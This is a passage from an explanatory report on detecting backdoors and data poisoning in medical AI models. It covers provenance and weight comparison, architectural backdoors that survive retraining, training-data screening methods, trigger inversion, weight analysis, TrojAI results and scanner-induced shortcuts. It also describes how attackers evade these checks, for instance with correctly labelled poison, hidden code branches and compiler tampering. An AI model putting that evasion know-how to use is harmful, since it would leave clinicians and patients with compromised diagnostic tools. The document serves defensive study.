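Many researchers do not release their models. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that only 13 of 113 deep-learning studies in leading radiology journals had shared theirs, compared with 88 of 120 studies that used traditional regression models. Regression models can be published as a short list of coefficients, which a reader can check for a suspicious term.

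*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is IARPA's final report on its research into hidden tampering. It describes vetting all the outside data and models an organisation uses as impractical for any one organisation to do, and recommends provenance checks as one of several protections.

### Comparison with the base model

Many medical language models are fine-tuned versions of a public model. Meditron, OpenBioLLM, Med42 and HuatuoGPT-o1 all have versions based on Llama or Gemma, according to *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026). A hospital can download the base model from its original publisher and subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model.

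This works best when the second model is supposed to be an exact copy, because any difference then needs an explanation, even if the attacker changed only a few weights. A copy in another file format will have a different hash, so the hospital has to compare the weights directly. The false-fact edit described earlier would leave a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. If the hospital subtracts one model's version of the edited table from the other's, every row of the result is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the key k.

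Many people share quantised copies of models, with the weights rounded to save memory. Each weight should differ from the original by no more than the rounding allows, but an attacker may be able to hide changes within that limit. A draft proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force cites 2025 research in which an attack on quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks.

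Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight, so comparing a model with its base can show that they differ but not whether the difference is malicious. Checking those weights for statistical signs of a backdoor is a separate task. An adapter is easier to compare because the hospital can confirm that the base is genuine and then examine only the much smaller adapter. None of this helps if the base model was already poisoned or if the backdoor is in a learned prompt.

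### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the architecture, where a comparison of weights may miss it. In the earlier example of the deterioration score, the poisoned model learned a weight of −6 for the trigger. The attacker could instead add a fixed rule to the model's code:

s_new = s − 6 × T(x)

T(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weights are identical to those in the untampered model, but a very ill patient with the trigger gets a low score. In an image network, the added rule would be a side branch that does nothing until it detects a particular pattern.

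Training changes the weights but leaves such a rule in place. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this on general image models by retraining them from scratch on photographs of faces. Retraining completely removed backdoors stored in the weights, but the architectural backdoor's trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. The trigger disrupted the model's answers without producing a chosen wrong one, though later attacks were more precise. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes another experiment on general images, in which an architectural backdoor succeeded 96.2% of the time after full retraining on clean data, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor.

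Reading the code is not a reliable defence. Childress and colleagues report that only 37% of professional reviewers in one user study noticed an added branch. Where possible, it is safer to ignore the supplied code and load the weights into the official version of the architecture from a trusted library. If the format stores the architecture and weights in one file, as ONNX does, the hospital can compare the file's list of operations with a list made from the official code. Neither method works for a custom architecture that has no trusted original.

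An attacker who controls the compiler, the program that translates a model for a particular type of chip, can add a backdoor after reviewers have checked the code. The hospital would have to compare the translated version as well, or do its own translation with trusted software.

Scanners have begun to look for suspicious branches in public models. Protect AI's Guardian scanner labelled SoccerTwos.onnx as containing an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues consider this and similar findings only suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches.

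### Proving how a model was trained

Records made during training could connect the finished weights to particular data and code. In the simplest version, the developer's software logs the hash of the dataset, the settings and the resulting weights, then signs the log. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that does this as the model trains. The log is easy to produce, but a dishonest developer could sign a false one.

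Some processors have a protected area that can sign a statement about which program ran there and which data it used, which can make it harder to lie about either. AICert and Laminator, two other tools that Erfan and colleagues mention, use such hardware. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip itself. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer, and notes that no commercial system yet signs answers in this way.

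An auditor can also repeat part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the examples and the random numbers used. The auditor picks some intervals, reruns them and checks that the results match. If there are 1,000 intervals, rerunning 50 at random takes about 5% as much computation as the original training. If the developer cheated in only one interval, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching it. If it cheated in 20, the chance is about 65%. Saving the weights of a 4-billion-weight language model 1,000 times would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and more for the other values needed to resume training.

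Two training runs rarely match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to accept small discrepancies, which gives a dishonest developer some room to alter the weights. If the dataset was poisoned from the start, the rerun will reproduce the backdoor and match the original model.

The mathematical proof of training that Goldwasser and colleagues considered would let the hospital confirm the whole run without repeating it or seeing confidential patient data, but it would take a lot of computing. Alber and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on 104.7 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²¹ calculations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. If a proof took 100 times as much computing as the training, proving a one-week training run would take almost two years on the same machines.

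## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

Anyone who has a model's training set can search it for poisoned examples. A hospital that downloads a model seldom has that set, so these searches are mainly useful to developers, auditors and hospitals that fine-tune the model. Hospitals that fine-tune can search only the examples they added.

The obvious way to search is to have people look through the examples. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were good, though not perfect, at spotting wrong labels in general image collections, but did little better than chance at spotting images that an attacker had altered slightly and left correctly labeled.

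The two standard automated methods date from 2018. In each, the developer trains a model on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, and then compares the activations that the training examples produce.

### Spectral signatures

After the white-square attack on chest X-rays, the images labelled "normal" include both healthy lungs and triggered pneumonia. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training amplifies the trigger's effect on the activations, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their method measures that effect:

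1. For every example with a given label, record the activations hᵢ, a list of numbers from a late layer of the network.
2. Subtract the class average h̄ from each list.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

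Poisoned examples should get high scores because they are a minority, so the class average stays close to the ordinary examples. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups are a distance D apart, the ordinary group is εD from the average and the poisoned group is (1 − ε)D from it. With ε = 5% and D = 10, those distances are 0.5 and 9.5, and the scores, which are the squared distances, are about 0.25 and 90.

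Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if ε is below one half and D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires a larger gap when poison is rarer: D must be at least about 11 times σ if 5% of a class is poisoned, and about 24 times σ if 1% is. The method can still succeed with smaller gaps.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a general collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same analysis did not work on raw pixels.

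The developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. If the guess is 5%, the method removes 7.5% of the data, most of it clean.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A backdoored network classifies an image of healthy lungs as normal because of their healthy features, but it classifies an image of pneumonia with the trigger as normal because it has detected both the pneumonia and the trigger. The activations should therefore differ, even though the output is the same.

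The method takes the activations from the last hidden layer, sorts them by label and compresses each list to about ten numbers, zᵢ. It then divides each class in two by choosing the centres m₁ and m₂ that

minimise Σ min(‖zᵢ − m₁‖², ‖zᵢ − m₂‖²)

Each example joins the cluster with the nearer centre. This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the developer has to check whether one of them is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clean classes usually split roughly in half and at worst 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. A slower check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it classifies those examples. If they are pneumonia images with the trigger, the new model should classify most of them as pneumonia. Chen and colleagues found this method the most reliable.

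In "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering", clustering the model's internal activations detected nearly all the poisoned examples among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. Clustering the digits' raw pixels instead was only 58.6% accurate.

### Both methods on chest X-rays

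Tamang applied both methods to the small chest X-rays with the white-square backdoor, and to CIFAR-10 with the same trigger. Clustering flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. Tamang also combined the methods in one score:

g = ½ × (spectral rank within the class, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (1 if clustering flags the example, otherwise 0)

| Data and poisoning rate | Poisoned share of the target class | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
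|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 3.7% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16.2% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33.3% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50.0% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The spectral method's decline on X-rays looks worse than it is because Tamang ranked the scores within each class, which puts some clean pneumonia images near the top of their own class however ordinary they are. Even if every poisoned image outranked every clean image labelled normal, the AUROC would be only 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three poisoning rates, almost the same as the measured values.

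The combined score beat the spectral score on the X-rays, but clustering alone found almost all the poisoned images, and Tamang did not show that combining the two methods improves on clustering. Requiring both methods to agree was worse. In one run at 5% poisoning, clustering found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. The agreement rule found only 145, because it accepted only the top tenth of each class by spectral rank, which was 145 images in the poisoned class.

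### When half of a class is poisoned

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang's proposed explanation is the 35% cutoff. If the target class originally makes up a share q of the data and the attacker relabels a further share p, the poisoned part of that class is

p / (q + p)

For CIFAR-10 this is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, which makes the cluster too large to flag. For the X-rays, 25.8% of which were originally labelled normal, it is 0.10 / (0.258 + 0.10), or 28%. By the same formula, the poisoned cluster exceeds the cutoff when the poisoning rate is above about 5.4% for CIFAR-10 and 13.9% for the X-rays.

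Tamang did not check whether the two clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones in the failed runs. If the clusters did separate them, Chen and colleagues' retraining test, which does not depend on cluster size, might have caught the attack.

The spectral method does not use a cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain its failure. Tamang does not explain the failure, but the distances in Tran and colleagues' proof suggest a likely reason. When ε is one half, the class average lies midway between the groups, so εD equals (1 − ε)D and both groups get similar scores. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5, and it was.

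In medicine, this problem would be most likely when the attacker's target answer is a rare diagnosis. If 1% of scans have that label, poisoning another 1% of the data makes half the class poison. An attacker who wants the model to miss disease would target the "normal" label instead. If 80% of scans have that label, the same amount of poison makes up only 1.2% of the class. That is far below the cutoff, but such a small share is harder for the spectral method to separate.

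Clustering also raised false alarms in two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, flagging 1,731 and 1,499 images. It flagged none in the unpoisoned X-rays. Tamang does not know why, but those counts are 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class, so in each run a single clean class may have split unevenly, with the smaller part falling under the cutoff. Chen and colleagues had seen clean classes split 70/30. A varied medical class, such as normal X-rays from several types of scanner, might split the same way.

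### Subtler poison

Poisoned images with a white square and a wrong label are easy to detect. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, generally using the least poison that still gave a high attack success rate. Spectral signatures found more than 80% of the poisoned images in five attacks. Activation clustering did so in four attacks but found none of the poisoned images in six. On unpoisoned data, spectral signatures wrongly flagged 15.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 39.1% of images in a traffic-sign collection, compared with 3.5% and 7.1% for clustering.

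Some of the attacks that escaped detection were designed to evade it. The attacker adds the trigger to extra images but leaves their labels correct, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and the activations of poisoned images stay closer to those of clean ones. Joe and colleagues did the same with patient records to confine a backdoor to heavier patients, which might also have made the poison harder to find. Tamang did not test such attacks, or faint triggers like the one Feng and colleagues put into skin images.

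Both methods also sort examples by label, so they do not apply directly to false articles in a language model's pretraining data, which have no labels.

### Starting from verified examples

Newer methods search with the help of a reference, usually a small set of examples that someone has verified as clean. Qi and colleagues' own method, confusion training, gives verified clean images random labels and trains a model on them alongside the suspect data. The random labels stop the model from learning the ordinary link between images and labels, but it still learns to link the trigger to the target answer. Examples whose given labels the model still predicts are suspicious. The method found at least 94% of the poisoned examples in every attack the team tried.

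Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 verified images per class. For each suspect image, SCR finds the weighted average of the verified images' activations that comes closest to its own:

rᵢ = hᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ hⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1

The remainder rᵢ is what the clean images do not account for. One large remainder may just come from an unusual image, but many remainders pointing the same way suggest a shared trigger. SCR first finds classes whose remainders share an unusually strong direction, then flags the images in those classes that lie furthest along that direction.

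On three general image collections, SCR found an average of at least 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 2.0% of clean ones. It flagged nothing in unpoisoned data. The tests covered twelve attacks, including some that used correct labels and one that, like Feng and colleagues' attack, hid its trigger in the images' frequency patterns. SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement of spectral signatures, found an average of 66% to 86% of the poisoned images, even though the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

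These results come from SCR's developers, and a method may do worse in other researchers' tests. For example, in Yang, Huang and colleagues' comparison, confusion training found none of the poison in two of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks. Its developers, Qi and colleagues, had reported catching one of those two types 96% of the time, though the two tests may have used different settings.

As published, SCR also fails on models with only two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "normal", because it would flag nothing. It treats a class as suspicious only if its shared shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation among classes. With two classes, each is equally far from the median, so neither can pass this threshold. Without the class check, SCR wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, so dropping the check is not a solution.

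*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) adds verified poisoned examples to the reference set. The main tests on CIFAR-10 used only 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each suspect image is to those 22, and SAGE removes the suspect image if the two poisoned ones account for at least half of the total similarity weight.

They first tested SAGE on three attacks that use no trigger and aim to make a model misread one chosen image, which in a hospital could be a particular patient's scan. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it never removed more than about 2% of the training set.

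It did less well against four backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% of the data and left every label correct. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining:

| Attack | No cleaning | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially optimised trigger | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
| Patch on selected images | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Blended pattern on selected images | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
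| Wave pattern on selected images | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

In the last three attacks, the attacker chose the images that would strengthen the backdoor most. SAGE helped in all of them, but a model whose backdoor still works 46% of the time has not been repaired. Han, Atefi and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade SAGE, and they warn that it may do worse on medical images because its similarity network was trained on ordinary photographs. SAGE also requires confirmed poisoned examples, so it is better suited to an investigation that has already found some than to screening a new dataset.

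A mistake in the verified set can ruin the search. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relied on 100 clean images, and it found 99.95% of the poison. When they replaced one of those images with a poisoned one, it found 3.11%. Since people often miss poison with correct labels, careful inspection is not enough to verify 100 X-rays. A hospital would do better to take them from an archive that the suspected attacker could not have edited, which dataset provenance records could help establish. Otherwise, it could use a method that needs no verified examples, such as the one Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) tested on general images in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

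## Examining an image or patient-record model for a backdoor

A hospital without the training data can still examine the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor, and weight analysis looks for statistical signs of one in the weights without running the model. Researchers have developed both methods mainly on general models. Few published tests of these methods use medical images, and even fewer cover models that outline tumours, read ECGs or use patient records.

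### Finding the smallest trigger for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a form of trigger inversion that later researchers often use for comparison. The method measures, for each class, how little of an image has to change for the model to choose that class every time. Making an untampered skin-lesion classifier call every image a melanoma would require altering much of each image, but a small mark is enough if the model has a backdoor with melanoma as the target answer.

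It describes a change by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each possible target class t, a program then searches for the m and Δ that

minimise Σ L(f_w(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first sum runs over a set of clean images and is small when the model answers t for nearly all of them with the change applied. The second adds up the mask's values, so for a mask of zeros and ones it is the number of replaced pixels. λ sets the penalty for a large mask, and the program adjusts it so that the change works on more than 99% of the images. The search needs white-box access because it uses the model's weights to calculate which small adjustment to the mask and pattern would help most.

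The result is one mask size per class. To decide whether any is abnormally small, the method calculates an anomaly index:

index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances between each class's mask size and the median mask size. The constant 1.4826 puts the index on roughly the same scale as a number of standard deviations. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median size.

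Suppose a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion has mask sizes of 12, 60, 66, 70, 72, 75 and 81 pixels. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 58, 10, 4, 0, 2, 5 and 11. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 5. The first class has an index of 58 / (1.4826 × 5), or 7.8, and the method flags it. The next highest index is 1.5.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same models. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method also flagged some classes that were not the attacker's target, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people.

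The recovered trigger often resembled the real one. For the traffic signs, its mask size was 14.7, compared with 16 for the attacker's white square. In two face models from an earlier attack, the recovered trigger looked different from the attacker's and appeared elsewhere in the image. One of these recovered triggers had a mask size of 311, while the attacker's covered 3,481 pixels. Investigators can therefore detect a backdoor from a recovered trigger and still not know what to look for in saved scans.

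Checking the face model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a faster version. Medical classifiers usually have far fewer classes, so speed is less of a problem. But with only two classes, the outlier rule fails for the same reason as SCR's class check. Both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so both indices are 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the masks is. A tester could instead compare the mask sizes with those of untampered models for the same task, if such models were available.

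### Backdoors that trigger inversion can miss

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger covers a small part of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this assumption fails for triggers that change an image's whole style. A medical example is the faint shading that Feng and colleagues added to skin images, which alters pixels across the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues' method, FeatureRE, also searches for the trigger's effect on the model's activations. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests on general image models, according to Reese and colleagues.

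Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) say that existing detectors fail against attacks on one or a few chosen images because these attacks have no trigger to reconstruct. The same limit applies to Kulkarni and colleagues' attack on groups of patients.

The search can also fail when the trigger is a simple patch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes settles on a poor solution and misses the real patch. It can also find a nearly perfect trigger for an unpoisoned class. On a general photo collection, the "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. A medical equivalent might be a patch that looks like a lung nodule, which a model should classify as a nodule.

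A backdoor that works only some of the time is harder to find. If the real trigger works on 60% of images, the program has to enlarge the mask until the change also works on most of the others, and the mask may no longer be unusually small. If the tester accepts a lower success rate instead, ordinary weaknesses can look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe this problem in object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image. The recovered triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, but patches could also fool untampered detectors more than half the time. An attacker who wants only some scans misread might accept a less reliable backdoor because it is harder to find.

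Many foundation models turn an image into a list of numbers without choosing a class, so Neural Cleanse cannot check them directly. In *BadEncoder* (2021), researchers put a backdoor into one such model and built classifiers on top of it. Neural Cleanse gave all the backdoored classifiers an index below 2, so it flagged none of them. *BadBone* (2026) reports a similar failure with another scanner, ABS, which passed all six of the paper's backdoored general image models as clean.

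Newer methods need less from the tester. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines general models that match images with text and use a learned prompt, the part that Hanif and colleagues poisoned in medical models. It requires the weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from a different source than the model's usual inputs. *Model X-ray* (2024), which despite its name is not about medical images, needs only the model's answers and about 60 clean images, so it could be used with black-box access. Childress and colleagues also describe DeBackdoor, which audits third-party models by searching for triggers. It needs little data and was almost perfectly accurate in experiments on several architectures.

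### Statistical signs in the weights

Training on poisoned examples changes the weights, and weight analysis tries to recognise the change. Reese and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect many models for similar tasks, some clean and some with a known backdoor.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and measures of how the rows of the weight table relate to one another.
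3. Train a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the suspect model and have the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

One test from the same report compares the weights for each class. In many image networks, the last layer has one row of weights per class. A backdoored model has to give the target answer for all kinds of images that contain the trigger, so the weights in the target class's row tend to add up to more than those in other rows. Suppose the sums for five classes are 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6 and 5.2. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the highest value and its neighbour by the full range, which gives Q = 1.6 / 2.1, or 0.76. That is above 0.71, the usual cutoff for five values, so the last class is suspicious. The test is useless for models with only two classes, because the gap equals the range and Q is always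 1.

Clean models also vary, by an amount that depends on the architecture and the data, so known clean and backdoored models help a tester choose a cutoff. This reference set can be large. In the experiments in *Model X-ray*, MNTD, a related detector that classifies models by their outputs, used 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored models. Preparing MNTD took about 12 hours with small, non-medical images. It could then check a model in 0.06 seconds, compared with about four minutes for Neural Cleanse.

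No comparable public collection of clinical models appears to exist. A hospital could train its own, but if each full-size X-ray classifier took 10 hours to train, 2,048 would take more than two years on one machine. It would also need suitable training data and the suspect model's architecture, and with those it could train a single clean model and use that instead.

Smaller collections are sometimes enough. One method reached an AUROC above 0.95 with 20 reference models on simple networks that classified tiny pictures of clothing. It also worked when the test models had a different trigger from the reference models.

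Weight analysis generally becomes less accurate as models grow, because an attacker can spread changes over more weights. Reese and colleagues expect it to work least well when a large network has a simple task, which leaves much of its capacity unused. A yes-or-no X-ray classifier built on a large general network is one example.

The units in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do the same calculation with their units in different positions. Comparing their weights one by one can therefore mislead. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised one detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit-recognition networks. But it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one group of photo models, because sorting discards the weights' positions, which can also be informative.

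### TrojAI's tests on hidden models

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, tested detectors on a larger scale. Its staff made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified photographs, found objects in scenes, recognised malicious software, navigated simulated environments or processed text, and none of the datasets was medical.

In each round, competing teams received models labelled as clean or backdoored, used them to build a detector, and submitted it as software. The US standards agency NIST ran each detector on hidden models, using computers without internet access so that the teams could not inspect those models. NIST also kept another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test through repeated submissions. Later rounds generally released fewer labelled models, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored.

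TrojAI first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that assigns every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69. One that assigns a clean model a 90% chance scores 2.3 on that model, and one that assigns it a 99.99% chance scores 9.2. Teams spent much of their time avoiding these large penalties for confident mistakes, so the programme switched to AUROC. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time.

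In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93. The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in later rounds:

| Round | Labelled models released | Trigger inversion, AUROC | Weight analysis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
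| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Simulated navigation, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulated navigation with random obstacles, August 2023 | 222 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The navigation scores in the third column come from a method that measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the model's decisions, without reconstructing a trigger.

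Neither weight analysis nor trigger inversion was better in every round, and methods of the same type could perform very differently. One weight-analysis method scored 0.99 on the September 2022 image models, while another scored 0.68. Trigger inversion did better on the harder object-detection round, which used more varied data and architectures, and it also did well in a round on large language models. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach overall, especially as models grew.

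TrojAI's closest test to patient records was a round on malicious PDF files. Each file became a list of 135 numbers, such as its page count, and a small network classified it as safe or malicious. The trigger set between 3 and 30 of the most influential numbers to particular values, and the attackers left all the files' labels correct. Weight analysis reached an AUROC of 0.99. This is encouraging for a small model such as a deterioration score, but the teams had 120 labelled models to learn from.

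Both approaches did poorly in the network-traffic round, where the models read 28-by-28-pixel images made from raw data. Tamang's chest X-rays were the same size, so detectors may also do poorly on medical image models. The small number of labelled models may have been one reason for the poor results. The weight-analysis detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A hospital should not rely on the probability a detector reports unless someone has checked it on similar models.

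### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar models

A detector can do well on one set of models by learning features peculiar to that set. Reese and colleagues checked for this by running detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One team's December 2020 detector did well on the December models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors became more general over time. By February 2021, some worked well on the February and August models and moderately well on the December ones.

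The same team's early entries in the February round were very accurate on the models it had been given but poor on the hidden ones. Scores on the two hidden sets were similar, so teams did not seem to be tuning their detectors to the hidden test.

All three rounds involved image classification. Adapting a detector to a different kind of task took substantial work, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text. A detector built for photographs may therefore perform quite differently on CT scans, which are three-dimensional and have no colour. One exception was a detector for navigation models, which scored 0.98 in a new environment without adjustment. But that environment was very similar to the one it was built for, and both penalised the model for moving into lava.

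The August 2022 round allowed 10 minutes to scan each object detector, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours because each image contains many boxes and each box could have many target classes. A new scanner, ODSCAN, cut this to a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising boxes. Software that marks lung nodules is also an object detector, but it usually has few classes, which should shorten the search.

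### Natural backdoors and shortcuts in medical images

Trigger inversion can also find a trigger that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. An attacker who discovers such a natural backdoor can use it as if they had planted it.

In medical imaging, researchers call this shortcut learning. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes it as a model's reliance on patterns that are easy for an algorithm to detect but potentially misleading. The article covers a study of knee X-rays in which models appeared to predict implausible traits. One was beer drinking, according to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*.

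Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, traced a shortcut used by deep learning models to the scanner that produced the images. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off. The researchers examined four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own marks on the images, including rings of noise and streaks from broken sensors.

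They then used calf images from 295 people, taken with two of the scanners. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Even after the researchers had corrected the visible marks, a network identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. It still scored 0.98 when given a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres.

Next, they trained disease classifiers on data in which scanner and disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with φ, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If each scanner supplies half the images and half the people are ill, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means 75% of the images from one scanner show disease, compared with 25% from the other.

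At φ = −0.5, the classifier tended to call images from the first scanner diseased and images from the second healthy. Its sensitivity differed by 31 percentage points between the scanners, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly identified, by 50 points. It did well on test data with the same correlation, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. A classifier trained on uncorrelated data showed no significant difference between the scanners. The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, and at a perfect correlation the model relied entirely on the scanner.

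The two scanners were slightly different versions of the same product, so images from two identical scanners might differ less. The disease was also hard to recognise, with an unbiased model reaching an AUROC of only about 0.77, which made a model more likely to rely on the shortcut.

No attacker was involved, but the result is much like a backdoor, because the scanner's noise in an image pushes the model towards a particular answer. If someone could copy the second scanner's noise onto a patient's image, the model might miss the disease.

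An attacker could also create such a shortcut on purpose. A dishonest contributor to a shared dataset could send mostly diseased patients' images from one scanner and mostly healthy people's images from another, all genuine and correctly labeled. The resulting model could be identical to one trained on data skewed by accident, so examining it could not reveal whether anyone had intended the flaw. Only records of how people collected and selected the data might show that.

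TrojAI's staff tried to limit natural weaknesses in their models by making them accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial inputs, but false positives were still a major problem. False positives could be more common on clinical models if their developers don't take the same precautions.

Ex-Ray, a filter that one TrojAI team developed, is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It uses clean images to find which activations distinguish two classes. If a recovered trigger changes mostly the same activations, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. Ex-Ray would probably classify the patch that looks like a nodule as natural, correctly. But if nearly all the clean images of diseased patients came from one scanner, it might also classify the scanner's noise as a normal difference between sick and healthy people. A hospital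 would want to know that its model relied on scanner noise, whether or not someone had planted that flaw.

### What a flag or a pass means

How much a scan result reveals depends on how common tampering is, which nobody knows for medical models. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of these and has a false positive rate of 5%. These are the expected results for 100,000 models:

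| Scan result | Tampered with | Not tampered with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or 1.8%, have been tampered with. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but very weak evidence of tampering. A pass lowers the risk that a model has been tampered with from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

The same detector would look far better in a competition like TrojAI, because about 95% of its flags are correct when half the models have backdoors. It would also be more useful to a hospital that already had reason to suspect tampering, such as weights that did not match the developer's hash. If that evidence put the chance of tampering at 1 in 10, a flag would raise it to 67%, and a pass would lower it to about 1 in 87.

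A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have the same error rates and both flag a model from the original 100,000, the chance of tampering rises to about 24%. But two trigger-inversion methods may well find the same natural backdoor, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of tampering. Combining trigger inversion with a check of the file's origin would probably give stronger evidence, because the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

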